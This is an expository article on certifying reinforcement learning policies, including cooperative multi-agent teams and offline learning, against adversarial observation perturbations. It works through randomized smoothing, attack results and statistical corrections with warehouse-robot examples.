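# Certified observation robustness for multi-agent and offline reinforcement learning

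## What does it mean to certify a policy against perturbed observations?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by rewarding it for good results. The agent acts on observations such as camera images, range readings and numbers from other software. A worn sensor or an attacker can make those observations wrong. A certificate of observation robustness is a proof that errors up to a stated size cannot change the agent's action, or cannot push its total reward below a stated level. Researchers adapted the main techniques from image classification to single agents around 2020 and to cooperative teams in 2022. For single agents, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extended the guarantees to users who care about the spread of outcomes as well as the average.

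### A policy and what it observes

A robot that carries parcels through a warehouse reads its position and its distance to the nearest shelf at each step, then drives forward, turns left, turns right or stops. The rule that turns a reading into an action is its policy, usually written π. Each step brings a reward, say +1 for a delivered parcel and −10 for a collision, and the total over an episode is the return. Many systems discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The action-value function, or Q-function, gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. An agent can approximate Q with a neural network and take the action with the highest estimated value.

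Now the robot's distance sensor develops a fault and reports 0.5 metres when the shelf is 0.4 metres away. The policy acts on the false reading, but whether the robot collides depends on the true distance. An observation perturbation like this one changes what the agent observes when it chooses an action, but not the true state of the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this idea. In state s, an adversary picks a false state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), which usually holds the states close to s. The agent draws its action from π(·|ν(s)), and the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. The adversary can represent sensor error as well as a deliberate attacker, so the model covers the worst error the sensor could produce, such as the GPS offset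 that sends a car into a wall in the paper's illustration.

Standard models of noisy sensing do not capture this worst case, because they give each false reading a fixed probability. The worst case can change which policy is best. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best with clean observations gets no reward once the adversary confuses the states, while a policy of random actions still gets some. Errors also affect later steps, unlike in photograph classification, since a robot's wrong turn changes where it is when the next reading arrives. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding along trajectories as a recurring theme of the field.

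### Empirical defences and certificates

One defence is adversarial training, in which an attack perturbs the agent's observations while it learns. Other methods penalise a policy whose output changes much between nearby observations. These defences often help, but the evidence for them is empirical, meaning that the attacks people tried failed or did less damage. Zhang and colleagues report that an early adversarially trained agent scored −5 under attack instead of −21 on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. Methods that keep the policy consistent across nearby observations did better, but *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports that they were not robust enough against later, stronger attacks.

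A certificate is a proven statement that an action or a reward bound holds for every perturbation within a stated limit, including untested ones. For example, if the warehouse policy earns a return of 50 with clean sensors, an attack within the limit lowers it to 30, and a certificate guarantees at least 22, then the worst-case return is between 22 and 30, and only 22 is safe to plan on. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares certified and attacked returns for agents trained in different ways. For some agents, the two matched over a wide range of attack sizes. Others scored the same as each other under attack but had very different certified returns, a difference that testing alone would have missed.

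A missing certificate does not by itself show that a policy is vulnerable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, from conservative methods, which either certify that none exists or give no answer. Conservative methods sometimes fail to certify a robust policy, but they scale better than exact methods, which had not scaled beyond moderate-sized networks by 2019.

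The stated limit is usually a bound on the ℓ₂ norm of the observation error, which is its straight-line length. An error of 3 centimetres east and 4 centimetres north, for example, has a length of 5 centimetres. A certificate for 5 centimetres covers drift and interference up to that size, but not a sensor that freezes and keeps reporting yesterday's position.

### Certifying an action and certifying a return

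Wu and colleagues defined two kinds of certificate. An action certificate applies to a single step. It guarantees that, at state s, π(s + δ) = π(s) for every perturbation δ of length at most ε. The largest ε for which the proof holds is the certified radius at that observation. A return certificate applies to an episode and gives a lower bound on the return when the adversary perturbs the observations within the stated limit.

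An action certificate can hold for a bad action as well as a good one. If the robot would drive into the shelf with a clean reading, the certificate guarantees that it will also do so with a slightly wrong one. A small certified radius also matters less at steps where the choice of action has little effect. In Pong, Wu and colleagues found small radii just after the ball sets off towards the opponent, when the agent's moves hardly matter, and larger ones as the ball comes back.

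If every action in an episode is certified, so is the return, because the agent acts exactly as it would with clean observations. This argument fails if even one step is uncertified. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, therefore certify the total reward directly and let some actions change. Their adversary has a single budget for the whole episode and can concentrate it on the steps where it does the most damage, while Wu and colleagues allow the same ε at every step. Radii from the two papers must be converted before they can be compared. An adversary that uses ε at each of H steps uses ε√H in total, so 0.01 per step over 500 steps equals a budget of about 0.22.

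Zhang and colleagues proved that the loss in expected return is at most a constant times the largest shift in the policy's action probabilities that a permitted perturbation can cause. This bound is general but weak. The constant is 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] times the largest possible absolute reward, which is 19,802 times that reward when γ = 0.99. Discounted returns then lie between −100 and +100 times the largest reward, so no loss can exceed 200 times it, and the bound is informative only if the probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. The bound is a reason to prefer policies that change little between neighbouring observations, but it would nearly always be too loose to be useful as a certificate for a particular robot.

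### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues gave randomized smoothing its standard form for image classifiers, and with "action" in place of "class" the method carries over to a single decision. Make many copies of the observation x. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of every copy, run the policy on each, and take the action that comes up most often. The original policy is now the base policy, and the majority rule built on it is the smoothed policy. Let p_A be a lower bound on the probability that the base policy picks the winning action under this noise, and p_B an upper bound on the probability of any other action. The smoothed policy then takes the same action at every observation closer to x than

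R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

Suppose the warehouse robot's readings are in metres and σ = 0.1. If the base policy drives forward on 90 percent of the noisy copies and stops on the other 10 percent, then p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, so R = 0.05 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.128. No reading error shorter than 12.8 centimetres can make the smoothed policy stop.

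A vote under random noise protects against a deliberate error because the noisy readings with and without the error largely overlap. An error δ moves the centre of the noise from x to x + δ. Among all base policies that drive forward on 90 percent of the original noisy readings, the one that loses the most forward votes has a flat boundary between "forward" and "stop", at right angles to δ. Even for that policy, the share of forward votes falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). An error of 10 centimetres leaves 61 percent, and forward loses its majority at 12.8 centimetres. The argument assumes nothing about the network inside the base policy, which is why smoothing works for large networks. Cohen and colleagues proved that the certified radius is also tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger one from p_A and p_B alone.

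More noise can either enlarge or shrink the radius. Doubling σ to 0.2 doubles R only if the votes stay at 90 to 10. If the extra noise makes the base policy less consistent and the votes drop to 70 to 30, R is 0.105, less than before. How much noise a policy can tolerate depends on the task. For Pong, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues recommend a σ between 0.01 and 0.03 for almost all the agents they tested. On Freeway, a game about crossing a road, three of the agents performed as well at σ = 4 as without noise.

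Wu and colleagues smooth Q-values instead of votes. They average each action's Q-value over the noise, rescale the averages to lie between 0 and 1, and put the highest and second-highest into the same formula. If Q-values range from 0 to 10, the top two averages are 8 and 7, and σ = 0.1, the radius is 0.016. The radius depends on the gap between the top two averages relative to the full range of Q-values.

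The guarantee applies only to the smoothed policy. The base policy may still change its action when an observation is off by a millimetre, so if an operator certifies the smoothed policy but installs the base policy on a robot, the guarantee does not cover that robot.

The guarantee also holds only with a chosen confidence, because nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network. The formula instead uses a statistical lower bound estimated from samples, and the resulting certificate is wrong with probability at most α. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy samples per image at α = 0.001. Using fewer samples limits the radius even if they all agree. With 100 samples, the bound on p_A at that α is at most 0.933, which gives the robot a radius of at most 0.15. With 100,000 samples, the maximum radius rises only to 0.38.

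In control, this sampling has to be repeated at every step. Wu and colleagues drew 10,000 noisy observations per decision at α = 0.05, or five million network evaluations per 500-step episode. Their α applies to one decision. A simple way to cover all 500 decisions jointly with 95 percent confidence would be to divide α by 500. A classifier can abstain when the vote is close, but a robot in the middle of an aisle has to do something, so Wu and colleagues' agents take the leading action whether or not it has a certificate.

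### The deterministic alternative

Bound propagation avoids sampling by starting with a range for each input and computing, layer by layer, ranges that must contain the network's intermediate values and outputs. If one reading lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and another between 0.9 and 1.1, then a unit that computes three times the first minus twice the second must lie between 3.5 and 4.5. When the lowest possible Q-value of the chosen action exceeds the highest possible Q-value of every other action, no permitted perturbation can change the choice. This guarantee is certain and applies to the network itself, without added noise. However, the ranges tend to widen from layer to layer until they are too wide to prove anything. CARRL, an early method, picks the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value, according to Li and colleagues. Wu and colleagues say it was suitable only for low-dimensional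 observations.

### Teams

Suppose two robots carry one long shelf between them. Each sees only its own surroundings, and both earn the same reward when the shelf arrives. The standard model of such a team is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, sets of actions and observations for each agent, transition and observation probabilities, one shared reward function, and a horizon or discount factor. At each step all agents act at once, and the next state and shared reward depend on their combined actions, called the joint action.

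No agent sees the full state, so each chooses actions based on the history of its own observations and actions. Good policies of this kind are very hard to find because there are so many candidates. With two actions, two possible observations and four steps, one agent already has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and a pair of agents has about a billion combinations. Amato writes that the most common approach is centralized training for decentralized execution. During training, a central program can use all information, including the true state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history and doesn't need to communicate.

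### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning drops a different assumption, that the agent can try out actions while it learns. The warehouse owner has a year of logs, in which each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The owner will not let an unfinished policy drive real robots to collect more data, so the agent must learn from the logs alone.

How much one can learn then depends on coverage, the degree to which the dataset contains the states and actions that the evaluated policy would reach. If the new policy would spend 20 percent of its steps in a narrow aisle that makes up 0.1 percent of the logs, each logged step there must be given a weight of 200, and a few atypical steps can dominate the estimate. Reweighting cannot help if the logs contain no steps in that aisle.

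A learned Q-function still produces a value for the empty aisle, and the usual training rule can spread any overestimate. Q-learning moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose three actions are possible in s′, each truly worth 5, but the logs contain only two of them. The network extrapolates a value of 9 for the third. The maximum selects this overestimate, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted future value in the previous step's target is 8.91 instead of 4.95. Further updates spread the error to earlier steps. An agent with access to the environment would eventually try the third action, receive 5 and correct the estimate, but an offline agent cannot try it.

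### What each setting removes

The single-agent method uses one vote over noisy copies of an observation to certify one radius. In a team, the adversary can perturb every agent's observation. If each of five robots picks its usual action on 90 percent of the noisy copies, independently of the others, all five do so together on only 59 percent. Certifying each robot separately avoids this drop, but Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if each of N tests is wrong with probability α, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as Nα. They add that a change in one agent's action may not affect the team's reward, so guaranteeing that every action stays fixed can be stricter than necessary. If the robots have memory, a false reading can also affect their later decisions.

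The action certificate remains largely intact in the offline setting. Adding noise to a logged observation and counting the network's votes doesn't require an environment, although the result holds only around recorded observations. The return certificate is harder to obtain. Kumar and colleagues estimate theirs from 10,000 episodes played with the smoothed policy, and the tree search of Wu and colleagues needs an environment that can go back to an earlier state and try another action. Neither method works with only a warehouse log. The remaining option is off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from data that other policies collected. The adversary makes this harder too, because it can change the robot's actions and so lead it into aisles that the logs hardly cover.

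## How does one agent's perturbed observation affect the rest of the team?

A false reading on one robot can affect its teammates in three ways. The robot may take a wrong action that changes the state the others face next, send the error in a message, or store the error in memory and take a wrong action later. A team can also fail when no error spreads between robots, because robots that run the same neural network tend to make the same mistake. A short proof shows when an error cannot spread, and its assumptions help identify how errors do spread.

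### When an error cannot spread

In a deterministic environment, the state s_t and the joint action a_t of a team of N agents determine the reward and the next state s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t). Agent i receives the observation o_i(s_t) and takes the action π_i(o_i(s_t)), with no memory and no messages from other agents. An episode with clean observations visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_H. If every agent has an action certificate at each of these states for perturbations up to length ε, then an attacker who perturbs every agent's observation by up to ε at every step cannot change any state, action or reward in the episode.

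The proof is by induction on time. Both runs start in s₀ because perturbing observations does not change the true state. Suppose the attacked run has reached the same state s_t as the clean run. Each agent then observes o_i(s_t) + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, instead of o_i(s_t), and its certificate at s_t guarantees that it takes the same action. The joint action and the reward are therefore the same, and both runs move to s_{t+1}. By induction, the two runs are identical until the end of the episode.

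The certificates only have to hold along the clean run, because the attacked run never leaves it. Five robots running for 500 steps still need 2,500 certificates, each with its own chance of error if it comes from randomized smoothing. The argument also holds when the environment is random, because it applies to each fixed sequence of chance events, but the certificates must then hold at every state the clean team could reach.

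### Wrong actions change the shared state

If one certificate is missing, the proof stops at that step. Suppose robot A misreads a distance, turns into an aisle and blocks robot B. B's sensors work perfectly, but B now observes a scene that never occurred in the clean run, and its certificates may not cover it. The difference between the two scenes is often larger than the certified radius. In the warehouse-style task in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026), each robot sees a small grid with a 1 wherever another robot stands and a 0 elsewhere. If a neighbour is one cell away from its position in the clean run, two entries change by 1, a difference of length √2 ≈ 1.41. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 and 100,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 0.38.

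He, Han and colleagues (2023) give an example of two agents heading for separate goals in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*. One sees the other in the wrong place, takes a straight path that looks safe, and collides with the other agent. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that agents under observation attack behaved fairly normally but failed to cooperate, so an operator who monitors each agent separately could miss the problem.

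A memoryless agent that sends no messages affects its teammates only through its actions, so any attack on its observations amounts to some attack on its actions. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) uses this to explain why EIR-MAPPO, a method trained only against wrong actions, also withstood observation attacks. However, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) cites EIR-MAPPO as a method that stayed vulnerable to such attacks. The two findings may be compatible, because a team that has learned to cope with a wrong action on a tenth of its steps can still fail when false observations cause one at every step.

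### Messages can carry an error that leaves the sender's action unchanged

The proof assumes that an agent's input depends only on the true state and its own perturbation. Messages break this assumption. Suppose robot A reads 0.5 metres instead of 0.4 and drives forward either way, so its action certificate holds. A also sends its reading to B, which takes a detour only if A reports less than 0.45 metres. B then wrongly skips the detour, although its own sensors are correct. Certifying A's action does not limit how much A's messages can change.

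Most experiments on this route tamper with the message itself, which is a more direct attack than falsifying the sender's observation. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that share the intermediate outputs of their neural networks. A change too small to notice could severely degrade the receiver's performance, though less so as the number of honest agents grew. *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (2021) describes how coordination quickly breaks down as malicious messages spread, and *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (2022) considers several corrupted messages that together mislead one receiver.

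*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) used gradients to choose which agent, messages and time steps to attack. This made attacks more effective in half of the thirty scenarios tested, so which message an attacker reaches can matter a good deal but often does not.

### Memory can delay the error

Many agents in teams have recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past observations from step to step. A certificate for the current action does not cover that summary. Suppose a robot keeps a running average of its measured distance to a shelf, m_t = 0.8m_{t−1} + 0.2o_t, and stops when the average falls below 0.5 metres. An attacker lowers ten readings in a row by 10 centimetres. While the robot is still far from the shelf, none of its actions change, but its average ends up 8.9 centimetres too low. Three steps after the attack ends, the average is still 4.6 centimetres too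 low. If the correct average is then 0.53 metres, the robot's is 0.484, so it stops unnecessarily even though its sensor readings are now accurate. If it stops in an aisle, it also blocks its teammates.

The induction fails for agents with memory because the true state and a permitted perturbation no longer determine the action. Mu and colleagues define each agent's policy on its history of actions and observations, but their certificate for each time step covers perturbations to only the current observation, so a sequence of these certificates does not cover a whole episode. Verifying a recurrent agent requires bounds on its memory as well as its actions.

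Memory can also help, since an agent that remembers earlier readings can discount a sudden false one. In work by He and colleagues, policies that used recent history did better under perturbation than policies that used only the current observation. But Li, Mao and colleagues found that neither recurrent nor non-recurrent networks had a general advantage. They also measured resilience, the return that a team collects after a perturbation has ended. They measured it from the disturbed state of the environment, so it captures the effect of a blocked aisle but does not isolate the effect of errors left in an agent's memory.

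### Shared networks make errors coincide

Teams of similar robots often share one set of network parameters, so each robot learns from the experience of all. Ahmed writes that, as a result, "the same wrong action is selected everywhere", but this is only true if the robots receive similar readings. When an attacker perturbs one robot's observation, the shared parameters do not change what the others see or do.

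When robots share a network, a single cause can make them all fail together. Suppose a reflective floor adds 10 centimetres to every robot's distance reading, and a trained network has a 10 percent chance of reacting wrongly to that error. If five robots have separately trained networks that fail independently, the probability that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. If they share one network and receive identical readings, it is 1 in 10. Parameter sharing therefore breaks the assumption that failures are independent, which engineers rely on when they count on spare robots to cover for a faulty one. The induction proof still holds, because it applies to identical and different networks alike. But one certificate for a shared network covers every robot that receives that observation.

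Li, Mao and colleagues found that parameter sharing often lowered robustness and resilience, and suggested correlated vulnerability as one reason. Experiments have not isolated this effect. In theirs, parameter sharing also lowered performance without perturbations, especially where agents needed different strategies, as in a power grid. Their follow-up analysis favoured sharing for teams of identical agents.

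### What the attacker is allowed to change

A guarantee for a team has to state which agents the attacker can reach and how it may divide its budget among them. Suppose five robots each have a certified radius of 12.8 centimetres. An attacker limited to 10 centimetres per robot cannot change any action, even though the five errors can have a combined Euclidean length of 10√5 ≈ 22.4 centimetres. An attacker with a team budget of 22.4 centimetres can use all of it on one robot and exceed that robot's radius. A team budget of up to 12.8 centimetres is safe, because no single error can be longer than the total.

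If the perturbation can be any size, the attacker can show a robot any reading and so trigger any action that its policy ever takes. No certificate can then guarantee that robot's action unless its policy always takes the same one. At best, one can bound the team's reward while the attacker controls one member's actions.

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked one agent chosen in advance, reasoning that an attacker may get into one machine but not all of them. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, gave every agent its own adversary.

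| Work | Agents under attack | Limit on the perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One | Described as minor, with its size measured afterwards |
| Mu and colleagues | All | Same ℓ₂ bound for each agent at each step |
| Han and colleagues | All | A permitted set for each agent; in experiments, a bound on the change in every coordinate |
| He and colleagues | All | A bound for each agent, which may differ between agents |
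| Li, Mao and colleagues | All or one | 0.1 for each of all agents, or 0.2 for one |

The table leaves out what the attacker knows, which affects attack results but not certificates.

### How much damage attacks have done

In an early experiment, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed that altering one agent's observations can defeat a whole team. They used a combat scenario in the video game StarCraft II, with five units on each side. The team was trained with QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents together by combining their individual Q-values into an estimate of the team's reward. The researchers first used reinforcement learning to find which actions by one unit would hurt the team most, then changed that unit's observations until it chose those actions. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and its win rate fell from 98.9 percent (99.8 in the paper's results table) to zero.

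In the same paper's comparison runs, making the unit act at random cut the reward to 11.1 and the win rate to 3.4 percent, so most of the damage came from one of five fighters not doing its job. There was also some sign that the effect spread to teammates. The victim usually hid until its team was nearly beaten, but it sometimes lured teammates away. Perturbing the unit's observation reduced the reward by 10.62, almost as much as controlling the unit directly, which reduced it by 10.65.

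The perturbations had an average ℓ₁ norm (the sum of absolute changes) of 8.3 over 96 features that range from −1 to 1. The ℓ₂ norm of a perturbation that size is between 0.85, if the change is spread evenly, and about 4.1, if it is concentrated on a few features. Even the smaller value is well above the 0.38 limit for smoothing with σ = 0.1, so a certificate at that noise level would not have ruled out the attack.

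Larger teams can sometimes still win most of their games when one agent is attacked. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested attacks on teams of eight in StarCraft II. With one victim, QMIX teams won 81 to 84 percent of their games, depending on the data used to build the attack. With two victims, they won 29 to 48 percent. Teams trained with VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' Q-values, won 29 to 68 percent with one victim and 6 to 10 percent with two. Lin and colleagues used different attacks, so team size may not be the only reason their results differ from these.

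Later attacks needed less access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attackers who can see observations but not the agents' networks. When agents could observe the full state, returns fell fastest in tasks that required close cooperation. In two StarCraft scenarios, one of these attacks was nearly as effective as one with full knowledge of the networks. In Ahmed's path-finding task, attacks that used the network's gradients cut an undefended team's success rate from 95.8 to 2.5 percent.

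The 2025 study by Li, Mao and colleagues is much broader, covering 18 tasks in four settings: robot hands, quadrotor drones, traffic signals and power-grid voltage. The researchers trained teams with three algorithms, varied 15 training choices such as the learning rate, and tested each team under 13 kinds of disturbance to observations, actions or the environment, for 82,620 experiments in total. The observation attacks were random noise, a gradient-based attack and a learned attack, each applied either to all agents or to one.

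Teams that cooperated well also tended to be robust under mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the attacks got stronger. The link exists partly because robustness was defined as the return under disturbance, and a team that starts with a higher return will usually keep a higher one when the disturbance is mild.

In the result most relevant to certificates, the researchers conclude that robustness to a small perturbation of all agents does not carry over to a larger perturbation of one. For a team of four with observations of equal dimension, the two perturbation budgets have the same joint length, so the total size of an attack does not reliably predict its effect. However, their statistical test supports only a weaker claim, that the correlations between the two kinds of attack differ from those within each kind (p < 0.05). Robustness to one kind could still help against the other.

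### Does a best robust team policy exist?

Han and colleagues model the problem as a state-adversarial Markov game, in which the agents share a reward and every adversary sees the true state. In a finite game, every fixed team policy has a worst adversary, so the worst-case return that a certificate bounds from below is well defined. However, there may be no policy that is best against its worst adversary from every starting state.

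Their example has two agents, two states and two actions. The agents earn a reward of 1 for choosing the same action in state 1 or different actions in state 2. The adversaries can make either state look like the other. With γ = 0.99, the best policy for clean observations is worth 100 from either state, but the adversaries can reduce this to 0 by always showing the agents the wrong state. If each agent instead tosses a coin to choose its action, the team gets 50 from either state. No policy is best from both states, because the agents can only guarantee 100 from state 2 by always choosing different actions, which earns them 0 from state 1.

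Han and colleagues also claim that a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent or adversary gains by changing its policy alone, may not exist for all states at once. The example printed in their proof, a variant of the same game, doesn't establish this, because it has an equilibrium in which both agents choose their actions by coin toss. Their actions then match half the time whatever any one agent or adversary does, so nobody gains by deviating.

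A simpler game shows that the claim itself is correct. A robot stays forever in one of two rooms, and the adversary can show it either room. Choosing "left" earns a reward in the first room, and choosing "right" earns one in the second. If the display reveals the true room, the robot responds correctly, and the adversary gains by swapping the displays. If the display doesn't reveal the room, "always left" is best in the first room and "always right" is best in the second, so no single policy is best in both.

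He et al., a group that largely overlaps with Han's, prove that an equilibrium exists when the state and action sets are finite, the agents share a reward, and the adversary's choices in each state correspond one-to-one to the false states it can show. The two-room game appears to meet these conditions as written, so the theorem seems to need a narrower reading. Han et al. describe the one-to-one condition as a restriction on the adversary's policy, and show that if the adversary always relabels the states in the same one-to-one way, the problem becomes an ordinary game with renamed states.

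Han and colleagues instead propose maximising the worst-case return averaged over the possible starting states. Finite games always have a policy that does this, but which policy it is depends on how likely each starting state is. If their two-agent game always begins in state 2, the agents should always choose different actions. If both starting states are equally likely, always choosing different actions averages 50, the same as choosing actions by coin toss.

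## How can randomized smoothing certify the joint action at one time step?

A certificate for a joint action must show that no agent changes its action when an attacker perturbs every agent's observation within the stated limit. Mu and colleagues (AAAI 2023) describe their method as the first for cooperative teams. They smooth each agent's policy, compute a radius for each agent, take the smallest, and apply a statistical correction for the errors that build up over many agents and steps. Computing separate radii is sound, but their correction does not guarantee that the joint action stays the same. A simpler correction does, with little drawback.

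### One vote on the joint action

The most direct approach treats the whole list of actions as one label. Suppose four warehouse robots work together. The algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to every robot's observation, runs all four policies and records the joint action, such as (forward, forward, stop, left). It repeats this thousands of times, then uses the vote shares of the two most common joint actions in the smoothing formula to compute a certified radius. If the most common joint action is not clearly ahead, Mu and colleagues set the radius to 0 and still have the team take that action.

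This gives a small radius even when each robot's choice is fairly stable under noise. Suppose σ = 0.1 metres and each robot independently picks its usual action on 90 percent of the noisy copies and a single alternative on the other 10 percent. All four robots pick their usual actions together on 66 percent of the copies. The runner-up, a joint action in which one particular robot deviates, gets 7.3 percent. The radius is then 9.3 centimetres, compared with 12.8 centimetres for a single robot with the same 90 to 10 split. With ten robots, the winning share falls to 35 percent and the radius to 6.9 centimetres. Many implementations don't estimate the runner-up's share and instead assume that it could have all the remaining votes. Four robots then get a radius of 4.0 centimetres, and ten get no certificate.

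Smoothing adds noise to the four robots' observations joined into one long list, so the 9.3-centimetre limit applies to the combined Euclidean length of the four errors. If an attacker perturbs all four observations equally, the certificate covers only 4.6 centimetres of error on each.

One robot whose action changes under noise can split the vote on the joint action, even if the other three never change theirs. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the same problem in image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel and the label of the whole image changes whenever one pixel's does. In their simulation with 100 components, one of them five times as error-prone as the rest, the joint method failed almost as soon as the components made any errors.

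The number of labels, one per joint action, also grows quickly with the number of agents. Four agents with five actions each have 625 joint actions. Mu and colleagues bound all the vote shares at once with a chi-squared approximation, so the stated confidence is approximate.

### A radius for each agent

The same noisy runs can supply a separate vote for each agent. Instead of counting joint actions, the algorithm counts how often agent n picked each of its own actions, and the smoothing formula turns the top two shares into a radius d_n for that agent. This needs no extra runs of the networks. The team radius is

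D = min{d₁, d₂, …, d_N}.

If each robot acts only on its own current observation, an error in one robot's reading cannot change another robot's vote. When every error is shorter than D, each is within its own robot's radius, so all the robots keep their actions. In the example, D is 12.8 centimetres, so the four errors can have a combined Euclidean length of up to 25.6 centimetres, compared with 9.3 for the joint vote. Adding robots no longer shrinks the radius by itself, but a larger team is more likely to include a robot with a small radius.

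The gain comes from each robot having its own sensors. The smallest radius therefore limits the change to each robot's observation separately, whereas in segmentation it limits the change to the whole image, because every pixel's label depends on that image.

Reporting only D discards useful information. If three robots have radii of 12.8 centimetres and the fourth has a radius of 3 centimetres, then D is 3 centimetres, but the joint action is safe against any attack that stays within each robot's own radius. An operator who sees all four radii knows which sensor to replace. The individual radii also matter because attackers may concentrate on one agent, as in some of the tests by Li, Mao and colleagues.

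Even when an attacker can change some robots' actions, the separate radii can limit how many. Suppose four robots each have a radius of 12.8 centimetres, and an attacker can add errors with a combined length of up to 20 centimetres. Changing two robots' actions takes a combined length of at least 12.8√2 ≈ 18.1 centimetres, and changing three takes at least 12.8√3 ≈ 22.2 centimetres, so the attacker can change at most two. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) studies the harder case where many outputs depend on a single perturbed input, and certifies how many of them can change together.

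### Two hundred chances to be wrong

With probability at most α, sampling error makes an agent's radius larger than its true vote share supports. The proof behind such a false certificate no longer rules out a successful attack within that radius, although one may not exist.

Four agents acting for 50 steps need 200 certificates. Mu and colleagues use α = 0.01 for teams. If the tests are independent and each uses its full 1 percent allowance, the chance of at least one false certificate is

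1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87,

and the expected number is two. At a single step, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4 percent. Without independence, the only general bound is the sum of the 200 error probabilities, which here is 2 and so rules nothing out.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error probability among the tests. Running each of the 200 tests at α = 0.01/200 = 0.00005 keeps the chance of any false certificate, called the family-wise error rate, at or below 1 percent, whether or not the tests are independent. Mu and colleagues mention dividing α by the number of agents, but they consider this too conservative, meaning that it would reject too many stable agents.

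They instead use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits a different quantity. For each agent, they test the null hypothesis that its most common action has a true vote share below one half. The p-value is the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the true share were exactly half. An agent passes when the procedure rejects its null hypothesis.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the H p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/H, and passes the agents with the k smallest. With four agents and α = 0.01, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. Suppose the p-values are 0.0001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.2. The Bonferroni correction compares each with 0.0025 and passes one agent. Benjamini-Hochberg passes three, because the third p-value, 0.006, is below the third threshold, 0.0075, and the fourth is above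 its threshold.

The procedure's extra passes come with a weaker guarantee. It controls the false discovery rate, which *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (Barber and Samworth, 2025) defines as the expected share of false positives among all rejected hypotheses, with the share counted as zero if none are rejected. If the p-values are valid and independent, this rate is at most α. A geneticist who screens thousands of genes and plans to retest the promising ones can accept a few false leads, but a joint action changes if even one robot turns the wrong way.

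### The importance factor

Mu and colleagues multiply each agent's p-value by an importance factor before running the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, because some actions hardly matter to the team, such as a wrong turn by a robot waiting at its destination. They adapt the factor from COMA, an algorithm that estimates during training how much each agent contributes to a shared reward.

The factor compares the team's Q-value for the current joint action with a counterfactual average. The average keeps the teammates' actions fixed and replaces agent n's action with each of its possible actions in turn, weighted by how often the smoothed policy's noisy samples choose it:

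IFⁿ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ P(agent n chooses a′) · Q(s, (a⁻ⁿ, a′)).

Here a⁻ⁿ stands for the teammates' actions, and the sum runs over all of agent n's actions a′. Suppose a robot drives forward on 90 percent of the noisy copies and stops on 10 percent. The team's Q-value is 8 if the robot drives forward and 3 if it stops. The average Q-value is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5, and the factor is 0.5.

When p is the vote share of the current action, the formula simplifies to (1 − p) times the gap between that action's Q-value and the average Q-value of the alternatives. The factor therefore depends on both how much the action matters and how often noise changes it. If the robot drove forward on every noisy copy, its factor would be 0, even if stopping would ruin the delivery.

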